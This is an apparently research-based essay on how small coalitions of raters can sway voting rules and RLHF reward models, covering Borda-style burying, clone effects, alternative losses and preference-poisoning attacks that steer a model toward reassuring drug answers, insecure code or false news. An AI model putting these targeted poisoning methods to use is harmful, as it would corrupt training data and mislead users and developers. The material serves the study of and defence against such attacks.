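The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that must change for the winner to change. If A beats B by 53 votes to 48, the margin is three. An attacker who edits five votes after the count succeeds exactly when the margin is five or less.

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, worked out how often the margin is small under plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and several other rules for three or more options. When all rankings are equally likely, the probability that the margin is at most $B$ is of order

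$$\min\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}},\, 1\right).$$

"Of order" means that the probability lies between two fixed multiples of this expression once $n$ is large enough. Each additional vote, up to about $\sqrt{n}$, therefore adds roughly the same amount to the attacker's chances. Xia proves the same bound for coalitions whose members all prefer the new winner, a stricter condition. The best previous general lower bound for a single such voter was of order $1/n^{67}$, too small to be useful in practice.

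An attacker may want to promote the option that would otherwise come last, such as an output that most raters reject. Under the Borda count, plurality and most similar rules, Xia shows that the chance of success is then of order $\min(B/\sqrt{n}, 1)^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of options. The exponent is $m-1$ because the last option can win only if the gaps between it and the $m-1$ other options are all small. With four options, halving a small coalition divides its chance of success by about eight, compared with about two when the attacker only needs to change the winner. The result assumes that coalition members prefer the last-placed option to the winner.

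### When some votes are already corrupted

Both results above assume that honest votes are independent. Xia relaxes this assumption by borrowing the contamination model from robust statistics. The votes are first drawn independently, and then an imaginary adversary changes up to a fixed share $\psi$ of them to make the result as easy as possible to overturn. The coalition acts afterward. The imaginary adversary represents the worst possible dependence among the votes and need not correspond to anyone who intends harm.

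If $\psi$ is above zero, the coalition's chance of success no longer shrinks as the panel grows, even if the coalition has just one member. A fixed share of $n$ eventually exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ by any factor, so the contamination brings the vote close to a tie, or reverses the majority, before the coalition does anything. On an evenly split panel of 101, 1% is a single vote, and changing it can reverse a majority 16% of the time. Changing 1% of votes can reverse the result 47% of the time on a panel of 1,001 and 95% of the time on a panel of 10,001.

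A developer with 10,000 raters could therefore face a serious problem if a hundred of them paste their items into the same faulty chatbot and its errors happen to favor the losing side. Bribing those raters as well would do little further damage. The model is a deliberate worst case, though, because it places the errors wherever they do the most damage. If 1% of votes were wrong at random instead, they would reverse an evenly split result only about 6% of the time.

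### A clear lean changes the scale

Most comparisons are not evenly split. If 60% of honest raters prefer A, A's expected lead on a panel of $n$ honest raters is $n/5$, whereas the typical margin in an even split grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) shows that when the split is uneven, a single rater's chance of deciding the majority falls exponentially with $n$.

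Suppose an attacker captures a share $\beta$ of raters at random and has them all vote for B. The remaining $1-\beta$ give A 60% of their votes, so A's share of all votes is $0.6(1-\beta)$. This falls to one half when

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.6} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The attacker therefore needs about a sixth of the raters when honest raters split 60–40, whatever the size of the panel. In general, if a share $p$ of honest raters prefers A, the attacker must capture a share $1 - 1/(2p)$ of the panel, which is 2% for a 51–49 split, 9% for 55–45, and 29% for 70–30. An attacker who can identify supporters of A and capture only them needs fewer raters. At 60–40, a tenth of the panel is enough.

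The table shows how often B wins when 60% of honest raters prefer A.

| Share of raters captured | Panel of 101 | Panel of 1,001 | Panel of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 19% | 0.3% | practically never |
| A sixth | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth | 66% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Below the threshold, adding raters helps the honest side, but above it, adding raters helps the attacker. Contamination works the same way. In Xia's model, if the population leans further toward one answer than the changed votes can offset, a coalition of about $\sqrt{n}$ raters again has an exponentially small chance of changing the result.

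A developer can't tell which situation applies from average agreement alone. *PrivacyAlign* reports 78% agreement, which would result if every item split 87–13. An attacker would then need 43% of raters to change a typical majority. But the same average would result if raters were unanimous on 56% of items and evenly split on the other 44%. Then a coalition of about $\sqrt{n}$ raters could have a large effect on nearly half of the items. An attacker targeting one subject would also look for its divisive questions.

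### No balanced rule is safer against altered votes

With two options, no balanced rule resists an attacker who changes votes after the count better than a simple majority does. Heilman proves this for every odd number of voters and every number of changed votes, using an argument he credits to Daniel Kane. Unlike the Majority Is Stablest theorem, the result is exact and holds without a limit on any one voter's influence.

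In the proof, each possible list of votes is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two lists that differ in one vote. A balanced rule gives half of the corners to A and half to B. An attacker who can change $k$ votes succeeds from any corner within $k$ edges of the other half. The safest rule therefore puts the fewest corners within that distance.

Harper's inequality, a theorem about sets of corners, identifies that rule. It implies that, among all sets containing half of the corners, a ball has the fewest outside neighbors. A ball is the set of all corners within a certain distance of one central corner. Under majority rule, the corners where A wins form a ball centered on a unanimous vote for A, and the corners where B wins form a ball centered on a unanimous vote for B. This settles the case of one changed vote. A ball together with its neighbors is a larger ball,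 so the same inequality applies again for two changes, then three, and so on.

Three raters choosing between two options can produce eight lists of votes. Changing one vote can reverse the majority on the six lists that aren't unanimous. Under a dictatorship, where one rater decides the outcome, changing that rater's vote can reverse all eight. With nine raters, one changed vote can reverse a simple majority on 49% of lists. This rises to 70% if the raters vote in three groups of three and the option that wins most groups wins overall.

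On the panel of 101, 68% is the lowest figure any balanced rule can achieve against five altered votes. If a developer wants one option to win more often, the best choice is a majority with a shifted threshold. Heilman knows of no such theorem for three or more options. Proving one might require a version of Harper's inequality for several sets at once, and it is unclear whether that version can be proved.

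### Rules that beat majority against a fixed coalition

Majority rule loses this advantage if the attacker has to choose the captured raters before anyone votes. Computer scientists have studied this case since 1985, when Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial asked how a group could toss a fair coin together even if some members cheat. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version. Honest members send random bits, and the cheaters are the coalition that votes last, seeing all of those bits before sending their own.

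Ben-Or and Linial found a voting rule that resists coalitions of up to about $n^{0.63}$ members, compared with $\sqrt{n}$ for a simple majority. The rule takes majority votes in groups of three, then groups the results in threes and votes again until one result remains. With 81 raters, the first round produces 27 results, the second nine, the third three, and the fourth the final result. Each rater has 50% influence in a vote of three, so their influence on the final result is $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, compared with 8.9% under a simple majority of 81.

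| Attack on 81 evenly split raters | Simple majority | Four rounds of three |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters captured in advance, voting last, can choose the winner | 43% | at most 31% |
| Five votes changed after the count can reverse the result | 73% | over 99.9% |

The repeated vote does better against a coalition fixed in advance, because its members usually sit in groups where their votes don't matter. It does much worse against an attacker who can see all 81 votes and look for groups that split two to one and whose decisions determine the final result. Such groups almost always exist. A developer who worries mainly about bought accounts would therefore prefer a different rule from one who worries about a dishonest employee with access to the database.

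This improvement has a limit, because Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that every balanced rule has at least one voter whose influence is of order $\log n / n$ or more. A simple averaging argument gives only $1/n$. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* explains how an attacker can use this result to build a coalition. The argument assumes that an additional vote for A never hurts A. The attacker captures the most influential voter and has them vote for A, which raises A's chance of winning by order $\log n / n$. The attacker then repeats this with the most influential remaining voter. After order $n/\log n$ steps, A wins almost every time. The same procedure works for B.

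Miklós Ajtai and Linial came close to this limit in 1993, using a random construction to prove that some rule resists coalitions of up to order $n/\log^2 n$. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) gave a version that a computer can build efficiently. The rule divides the voters into small blocks in many different ways. A division passes if at least one block votes unanimously for A, and A wins only if every division passes. With suitable overlaps between the blocks, a coalition of this size has little power, whichever voters it contains. The rule is only nearly balanced, since A's chance of winning with honest voters may be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

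Filmus and colleagues describe the gap between $n/\log^2 n$ and $n/\log n$ as a longstanding open problem. Either way, the share of voters needed to control any one-round rule of this kind shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

More complicated rules lose most of their advantage over majority if the attacker can choose whom to capture as the votes come in. This flexibility doesn't help against majority rule, because the raters who haven't voted yet are interchangeable, but it can help a lot against more complicated rules. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) recounts Ben-Or and Linial's conjecture that no procedure can survive more than about $\sqrt{n}$ captures of this sort. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved it up to logarithmic factors in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020), even for procedures with many rounds and messages of any length.

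Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attacker calculates how much each coming message is likely to change the expected result. The larger the typical change, the more likely the attacker is to capture the sender, and it then tilts the captured sender's message only moderately toward the desired result. They connect this with poisoned training data. If it is uncertain whether a trained model will have some property, then training on data from $n$ sources resembles a coin toss with $n$ participants, and capturing about $\sqrt{n}$ sources could nearly determine whether the model has that property. But their attacker has unlimited computing power, and the theorem guarantees control in only one direction, which may not be the one the attacker wants.

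### Raters who send more than one bit

Many raters score outputs, rank several of them or write explanations instead of just choosing between A and B. A rule could use all of this to reach a yes-or-no decision, but for a long time it was unclear whether the extra information could protect that decision from small coalitions of raters.

A voting rule can protect one of the two results from a few captured voters. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) describes a rule under which each of $n$ voters sends a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the answer is yes only if nobody sends 0. This works like NVIDIA's rule that one "invalid" mark removes an item. With 40 voters choosing at random, the answer is yes 36% of the time. Five captured voters can raise that only to 41%, because any of the other 35 may still send a 0. But a single captured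 voter can force a no every time by sending 0.

A 1992 paper claimed that a small coalition could always force whichever result it wanted. Friedgut noticed that an example in the same paper, essentially the rule just described, disproved the claim. In 2004 he published a weaker conjecture, that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two results.

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in September 2026 that for any rule, any message length and any fixed chance of failure, a coalition of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ voters can force either yes or no. In their proof, they capture voters one by one, each time choosing someone who can make a no noticeably more likely. If this continues long enough, the coalition can force a no. If it stops early, none of the remaining voters has much power to cause a no, and a coalition of at most $\sqrt{n}$ voters can then force a yes.

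Within weeks, ChatGPT-6 Astra found a simpler proof after Friedgut suggested which earlier tools to try. The new proof also reduces the coalition to order $n/\log n$, the same order as for single-bit votes. Longer messages therefore cannot make a one-round rule safe against a small share of a huge electorate. They can still determine which result a coalition can force, which matters because a developer may care much more about wrongly accepting an output than about wrongly rejecting one.

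### What these limits leave open for a panel of forty

Results stated as "of order" some formula omit constant factors, which matter more than the formula when the panel is small. For 40 raters, $\sqrt{n}$, the expression for majority, is 6.3. The Ajtai-Linial expression $n/\log^2 n$ is 2.9 with natural logarithms and 1.4 with base 2, so if the constants are ignored, the supposedly stronger rule does worse than majority. It overtakes majority at about 5,500 raters with natural logarithms and at 65,536 with base 2. Changing the base only changes a constant factor, so neither number reliably predicts where the rule would overtake majority in practice. A developer would have to build the rule for a given panel and compute its resistance directly.

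The proofs can be even less informative. Friedgut's version takes the entire panel as the coalition unless $\varepsilon \ln n$ exceeds a constant that is at least 2, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed chance of failure. A panel of 40 never meets this condition for the values of $\varepsilon$ that the theorem covers. For a 95% chance of success, the panel would need more than $10^{17}$ raters. The general theorem of Mossel and colleagues guarantees that a coalition can elect either of two evenly matched options with 95% probability if it has about $115\sqrt{n}$ members, which is over 700 on a panel of 40. The table above shows that, on large panels, about $2\sqrt{n}$ members are enough for a majority vote. The theorems describe how risk changes as $n$ grows without limit, and their constants are no guide to the safety of a real panel.

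The effect of captured raters on a simple majority can be calculated exactly. If four of 40 raters vote for A regardless of what they see, each of the other 36 is independently as likely to vote for A as against it, and a coin toss breaks ties, A wins 74% of the time. Some of the optimality results also hold for panels of about this size. Heilman's theorem covers a panel of 39 or 41. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved in 1989, according to *Optimally-secure Coin-tossing against a Byzantine Adversary*, that threshold rules, which include majority, are optimal for every $n$ and every number of captures when each participant sends one random bit and the attacker chooses targets as the bits are sent.

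## The voting rule a reward model applies

The results on majority votes assume that raters choose between two outputs. A language model can answer a prompt in many ways, and a reward model has to score them all on one scale. When raters disagree, ordinary training ranks the outputs by the Borda count. Under that rule, a rater can sometimes make a favored output win by lying, which would not help in a majority vote between two outputs.

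### The Borda theorem

The Borda score of an output is its average success against the alternatives. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer output $y$ to output $z$, and there are $m$ outputs,

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z),$$

where comparing an output with itself counts as a tie, or one half. In elections, voters usually award points instead, one for every option they rank lower. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points and a last place 0. Both versions produce the same order.

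Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons scores one output higher than another exactly when the first output's Borda score is higher. They assume the developer draws pairs uniformly from a fixed set of outputs, there are enough labels to know every $P(y \succ z)$ exactly, and the reward model can give each output any score.

The proof starts from the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each output's score $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

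$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z).$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $y$ across all its opponents, and the right side is the number in the data. Training therefore matches each output's overall win rate, but not necessarily its result against any particular opponent. Let $F(t)$ be the predicted wins of an output with score $t$. $F$ is the same for every output and always rises with $t$, so an output that wins more must have a higher score.

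This short version of the proof comes from Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also allow some outputs to appear more often than others, in which case the Borda score gives more weight to comparisons with the more common outputs. The early authors assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, which matters because a group's preferences usually don't follow the model when its members disagree.

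Even when raters vote honestly, the winner can be an output that most of them would reject in favor of another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, but B gets the higher score because its average share of the vote across its two comparisons is 65%, against 60% for A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over strong support. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes, a language model trained by reinforcement learning without the KL term would always produce the output with the highest Borda score, however small its lead.

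### Burying a rival

Suppose ten raters rank five outputs, A to E. Six put A first and B second, and four put B first and A second.

| Raters | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Six who prefer A | 24 | 18 |
| Four who prefer B | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 36 | 34 |

If one of the four raters who prefer B moves A from second place to last, A drops to 33 points and B wins with 34, even though six of the ten raters still prefer A to B. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. In a majority vote between A and B, the same rater could help B only by voting for it.

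One rater's lie can make the trained model produce B more often than A. Suppose the raters are evenly divided over C, D and E. With honest rankings, A's fitted score is about 0.41 higher than B's. This fit needs a small penalty on large scores, because no honest rater prefers C, D or E to A or B. After the lie, B's score is about 0.16 higher, and the reward model predicts that only 46% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% of the labels on that pair favor A. If $\beta = 5$ and the old model produced A and B equally often, training on the honest labels would make A appear about 7.6 times as often as B, while training on the labels that include the lie would make B appear about twice as often as A.

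Burying also reduces the share of raters an attacker has to capture. Suppose honest raters split 60–40 between A and B and rank all other outputs lower. The attacker captures a share of raters at random and has them put B first and A last. On a large panel, B overtakes A once that share exceeds $0.2/(m - 0.8)$, where $m$ is the number of outputs.

| Number of outputs | Share of raters the attacker must capture |
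|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1.0% |

With two outputs, the threshold is one-sixth, the same as in a majority vote. Each additional output that honest raters rank below A gives the attacker another comparison in which to make A lose.

A's supporters can retaliate by burying B. If all ten raters in the first example rank their favorite's rival last, A gets 24 points and B gets 16. An output that everyone honestly ranks third would then move up to second on every ballot, collect 30 points and win. A developer would have trouble recognizing this as manipulation, because a rater could sincerely hold any of these rankings.

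### Raters who see only assigned pairs

Most RLHF raters judge the pairs they receive instead of ranking five outputs, which limits their ability to bury an output. A rater who never sees A beside C can't bury A under C. Five outputs make ten possible pairs, and burying A requires false labels on three of them. A rater who receives one random pair has a 30% chance of getting one of those three, and a single label among thousands makes almost no difference.

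This protects the developer from a lone rater, but much less from a coalition. A Borda score is an average of pairwise results, so ten false labels have the same effect whether they come from one person or ten. Captured raters who supply 5% of the labels on every pair change the scores, on average, as much as if 5% of raters had ranked all the outputs and buried A. The thresholds in the table still apply, but to shares of labels instead of shares of raters. On the seven other pairs, captured raters can answer as an honest supporter of B would, which helps them avoid suspicion.

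The number of answers per prompt is a more serious limit. If each prompt has only two answers, there is no third answer to bury a rival under, and the Borda count is just a majority vote. But a reward model also learns from features that answers to different prompts share, so captured raters could bury any kind of answer they can recognize, as the student in the college-admissions example could with answers about choosing a campus. How far the effect would spread depends on how the network generalizes, which the Borda theorem doesn't cover.

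Some developers do collect full rankings. The InstructGPT team asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). Nine answers yield 36 comparisons, all from the same person. This rater can bury an answer but, as the only judge of that prompt, can also simply put the preferred answer first.

### Raters who supply more labels

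The Borda count gives every rater the same weight only if the developer samples raters uniformly, an assumption that Siththaranjan and colleagues state in their appendix. Otherwise a rater's weight is proportional to how many labels they supply.

In the example with ten raters, suppose one of B's four supporters supplies $w$ times as many labels as each of the other raters, spread evenly over all pairs. A's total becomes $33 + 3w$ and B's becomes $30 + 4w$, so B wins if $w$ is greater than 3, even if every rater labels honestly. If this rater also buries A, any $w$ above 0.75 is enough.

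A developer can restore equal weight among raters by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater supplied. This requires a record of who supplied each label, which the public HH-RLHF files lack. It also gives every account a full vote, even an account with only one label. An attacker with forty rented accounts could then get forty full votes with very little work. Limiting the number of labels per account avoids giving new accounts so much weight, but it doesn't stop an attacker from renting more accounts.

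### Near-copies of an output

An attacker may not need false labels if they can influence which outputs raters compare. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, but red gets more Borda points because everyone prefers it to green.

Adding near-copies of these colors changes the totals further. The table assumes that people are evenly divided between a color and its copies.

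| Options compared | Points for red | Points for blue | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 2 | 3 | Blue |
| Red, blue and green | 7 | 6 | Red |
| The three colors and one copy of green | 12 | 9 | Red |
| The three colors and three copies of red | 14.5 | 15 | Blue |

Copies of green help red because all five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green. Copies of red hurt red because red wins only half of its comparisons with its own copies, while blue wins three-fifths. So either red or blue can win, depending on which color is copied, even though the same five people answer honestly each time.

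Voting theorists call such copies clones, and they call a rule that ignores them independent of clones. In RLHF, clones arise even without an attack because a language model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies are easy to merge but paraphrases are harder to handle. Raters may also affect what appears in the data. Anthropic's raters wrote their own questions for HH-RLHF, so a coalition could ask many questions that tend to produce one kind of answer.

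Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one barely changes any score. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, isn't robust. In an experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After they added near-copies to the data, it gave its highest average score to descriptions about art.

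Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Several paraphrases therefore share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. The team proves that this version is robust, and the scores in the Paris experiment hardly changed when the copies were present. However, the proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, while most answers in real datasets appear in only one comparison. An attacker could also exploit the weighting, since a very unusual answer has few neighbors and may receive a large weight.

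### When RLHF follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can ignore what most raters want. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of outputs to a prompt, possibly a different rater for each pair, and prove that RLHF then puts an output first if it wins all its comparisons. If the labels fit a complete ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

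With one label per pair, every $P(y \succ z)$ is either 0 or 1, so an output's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beats. Copeland's rule ranks outputs the same way, and it always elects an option that beats every other, if one exists. The theorem is correct, but each majority in it is one person. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also makes the result conditional on a single evaluator.

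This gives little protection against a small coalition. In the earlier example, the population splits 60–40 between A and B and ranks C, D and E lower. The attacker captures 10% of raters at random and has them rank B first and A last. If the developer draws a new rater for each pair, A beats B with probability 54% and each of the other three with probability 90%. The table shows how often A or B wins all four of its comparisons.

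| How the developer labels each pair | A wins all four | B wins all four |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, no attack | 60% | 40% |
| One rater, 10% captured | 39% | 46% |
| Majority of three raters, 10% captured | 51% | 44% |
| Majority of a very large panel, 10% captured | nearly always | almost never |

The coalition makes B more likely than A to win every comparison, even though 54% of all raters, including the captured ones, still prefer A. A very large panel would protect A only if the developer takes the majority on each pair before training. If the developer pools the individual labels, B gets the higher score because the coalition's 10% share is well above the 4.8% threshold for burying among five outputs.

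Applying the theorem to a whole dataset raises a further problem. A particular pair of answers may be judged by only one person, but thousands of people may judge answers of the same two kinds, such as a cautious reply and a blunt one. A reward model that scores the two kinds by their shared features effectively pools those labels, so the shares are no longer 0 or 1. An attacker usually wants to affect a kind of answer across many prompts, and at that level the data may resemble the Borda theorem's much more than the single-label case.

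Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to labeling costs. They warn that developers who collect several labels per comparison would lose this agreement unless they also changed how they train.

### Reward models that cannot fit every score

Both theorems assume that the reward model can give each output any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, and this restriction can cause worse failures than ignoring a majority. Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry training can violate even unanimity, producing a reward model that reverses a preference every rater shares. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the same failure affects every strictly convex loss that can fall below its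 value at a tie, so small changes to the usual formula don't prevent it.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a single rater and three outputs. The rater likes output $a$ best, then $c$, then $b$. Output $a$ differs greatly from the other two on one feature, while $b$ and $c$ are almost identical. If the model's weights can't exceed a fixed total size, it reduces its loss most by putting nearly all the weight on the feature that separates $a$ from the others. That feature slightly favors $b$ over $c$, so the model ranks $b$ above $c$ even though the only rater prefers $c$.

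With several raters, disagreement limits the weights in a similar way, because large weights produce large losses on disputed pairs. Comparisons that are more common or involve bigger differences between outputs then have more influence on the weights. In principle, a coalition that labels such comparisons could reverse the model's ranking of two outputs even when every rater agrees on which is better.

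A more flexible model doesn't completely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. Each proof builds a dataset to make a model of a given size fail, so it doesn't show how often large reward models fail on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, for weighted sums of features, a developer can restore unanimity by choosing comparisons whose feature differences are all the same size and cover all directions equally. The model can still contradict a majority under these conditions.

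### Changing the rule by changing the loss

The Borda count comes from the training formula, called the loss, so a different loss can apply a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares the rules that several losses apply. Two common alternatives to the usual loss, the exponential and hinge losses, also behave like the Borda count.

One of their replacements approximates Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts as few pairwise votes as possible. In its simplest form, the loss for a label is

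$$\sigma\big(-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))\big).$$

This reduces the effect of a surprising label. Suppose the scores give the better output a 90% chance of winning. Under the usual loss, one false label then cancels nine honest ones. Under the Kemeny-style loss, a false label has the same small effect as an honest one, so the nine honest labels easily outweigh it. Burying A under C then achieves nothing unless the coalition is large enough to reverse the majority between A and C.

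Because the effect is small, honest labels will be slow to correct scores that are confidently wrong early in training. This loss also isn't convex, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

An and colleagues also propose a loss meant to approximate Copeland's rule. It rewards each correct comparison by an amount that levels off as the score gap grows, and it penalizes large gaps. They prove that it favors the majority's choice on any single pair. Over many pairs, however, it differs from Copeland's rule because it weights each pair in proportion to the size of its majority. When the reward levels off very sharply and the penalty is weak, minimizing the total loss is equivalent to applying Kemeny's rule. When the penalty is strong enough to keep all gaps small, the fitted scores again follow the Borda order. A developer who adopted this loss to prevent burying would therefore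 have to check how sharply the reward levels off and how strong the penalty is.

Xiao and colleagues get Copeland's rule more simply, by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority label and training with the usual loss. They prove that the resulting scores rank outputs by the number of majority contests they win, provided the model can give each output any score. In the example with ten raters, A wins all four of its contests by majority, and the rater who buries A doesn't change any of those results. For models restricted to weighted sums of features, Micha describes a modified version of Copeland's rule that respects both unanimity and pairwise majorities. An and colleagues note that this version requires a series of feasibility checks and, unlike an ordinary loss, isn't differentiable.

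Another option, suggested by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train a model to predict what share of raters would prefer one output to another, then apply a voting rule to those predictions. The developer could then compare several rules without collecting new labels. These pairwise shares are enough to compute the Borda count and Copeland's rule, but not plurality, which depends on raters' first choices.

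Under Copeland's rule, which follows majorities, a few votes can change the result of a close contest, and the whole contest then counts for the other side. This fits Heilman's simulations, in which rare random errors changed the Copeland winner much more often than the Borda winner. Switching from Borda to Copeland would therefore help most where honest raters clearly favor one output and a minority tries to bury it. On closely divided questions, the switch could make a small coalition more effective.

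Experiments so far reveal little about this trade-off. An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic preferences, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem for learned voting rules. Taking a majority vote would also change nothing in datasets with one rater per item, such as HH-RLHF and PRISM.

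## Small shares of bad labels aimed at narrow targets

The thresholds for majority votes and for burying are shares of the votes on particular outputs. A preference dataset covers thousands of subjects, but an attacker may care about only one. A coalition that supplies a tiny share of all labels can still supply most of the labels on that subject.

### A rare topic in a large dataset

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons with one label each, and captured raters supply 0.5% of the labels, or 500. Honest raters supply the rest, including 200 on a rare topic. If the captured raters spread their labels across topics as the honest raters do, about one falls on the rare topic and makes no difference. If they put all 500 on that topic, they supply 71% of its 700 labels.

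Suppose the attackers target the side effects of one drug. All 200 honest labels on this topic favor cautious answers, and all 500 false labels favor reassuring ones. A reward model that learns this topic separately from the others scores reassuring answers higher by $\ln(500/200)$, or about 0.92. If $\beta = 5$ and the old model gave both kinds of answer equally often, the new model gives the reassuring kind 99% of the time. Its answers on other topics stay the same, so a test of general quality wouldn't reveal the attack.

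Training can make an answer more common only if the model could already produce it. A score gap of 0.92 multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer over a cautious one by about 98. If the old model gave a reassuring answer once in a million attempts, the new one gives it about once in ten thousand. The same 500 labels can therefore have a large effect if the model already gave reassuring answers fairly often, but very little if it almost never did.

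### Why labels on other topics give little protection

A real reward model also carries labels over from one topic to another, through the features that answers share. The effect is easiest to calculate when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected answer in one comparison, and let $u$ be the same difference for a pair of answers to another prompt. One training step of size $\eta$ on the first comparison changes the score gap in the second by

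$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot v)\big)\,(v\cdot u).$$

The last factor measures how much the two comparisons have in common. It is large for similar answers to similar prompts, and close to zero for unrelated ones. Thousands of honest labels about cooking or programming therefore do little to correct the scores of answers about a drug. Because features such as tone appear in every topic, honest labels on other topics offer some protection, but false labels can also affect scores outside their own topic.

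In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study how many labels an attacker has to reverse in a simplified form of DPO, where an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing the label on a comparison shifts the total pull on the weights by the same amount whatever the current scores are, because the honest and false labels pull in opposite directions with strengths that add up to 1.

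Training stops where all the pulls cancel. To make it stop at a model of the attacker's choice, the reversed labels have to cancel the pull of the honest data at that point. The number of reversals must therefore be at least

$$\frac{\text{pull of the honest data at the attacker's target}}{\text{largest shift that one reversal can cause}}.$$

If the target differs from the honest model only in the features of one topic, honest labels that share none of those features add nothing to the numerator. Doubling the honest labels on that topic roughly doubles the numerator. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed. These conditions hold when individual labels have weak effects in many different directions, so that no small group of labels has a large combined effect.

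The experiments use comparisons derived from Reddit votes. In a set of 50 comparisons, reversing seven labels moved the trained model 0.224 away from the honest one, measured by the total difference in answer probabilities, and left it about 0.012 from the target. Another test reversed ten of 401 labels. The team built each target from a set of reversals, so a successful attack always existed. The tests therefore confirm the calculation but don't show how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for other reasons.

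*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker may also need to change fewer labels than a simple count suggests. The attacker is a rater who controls only the labels. If the reward model has $k$ fixed features, the labels affect its fit only through $k$ totals, one for each feature. Many different sets of labels give the same totals and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can use the set that differs least from the honest labels. This reduces the number of changed labels most when the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. The theory assumes the attacker can see the whole labeled dataset, which few raters could.

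### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied attacks by a user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and with KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Of 2,000 training examples, 200 represented the attacker's votes and 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

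The team then asked the model questions with two possible answers, one true and one false. In an attack about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51% in one version and 65% in the other. In an attack with false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed. When the team mixed 100 of the attacker's votes with 10,000 ordinary ones, making them 1% of the data, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

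It is much easier to influence which of two given answers a model chooses than what it writes itself. When the team asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% from the attacker. With 5,000 bad examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. But with only 200 bad examples of insecure code, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen an existing behavior more easily than it can teach a new fact. This matches the drug example, in which a rare answer stayed rare.

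The training method mattered too. Under DPO, the same attack produced the false choice in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers, far below the 51% and 65% in the main experiment. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO.

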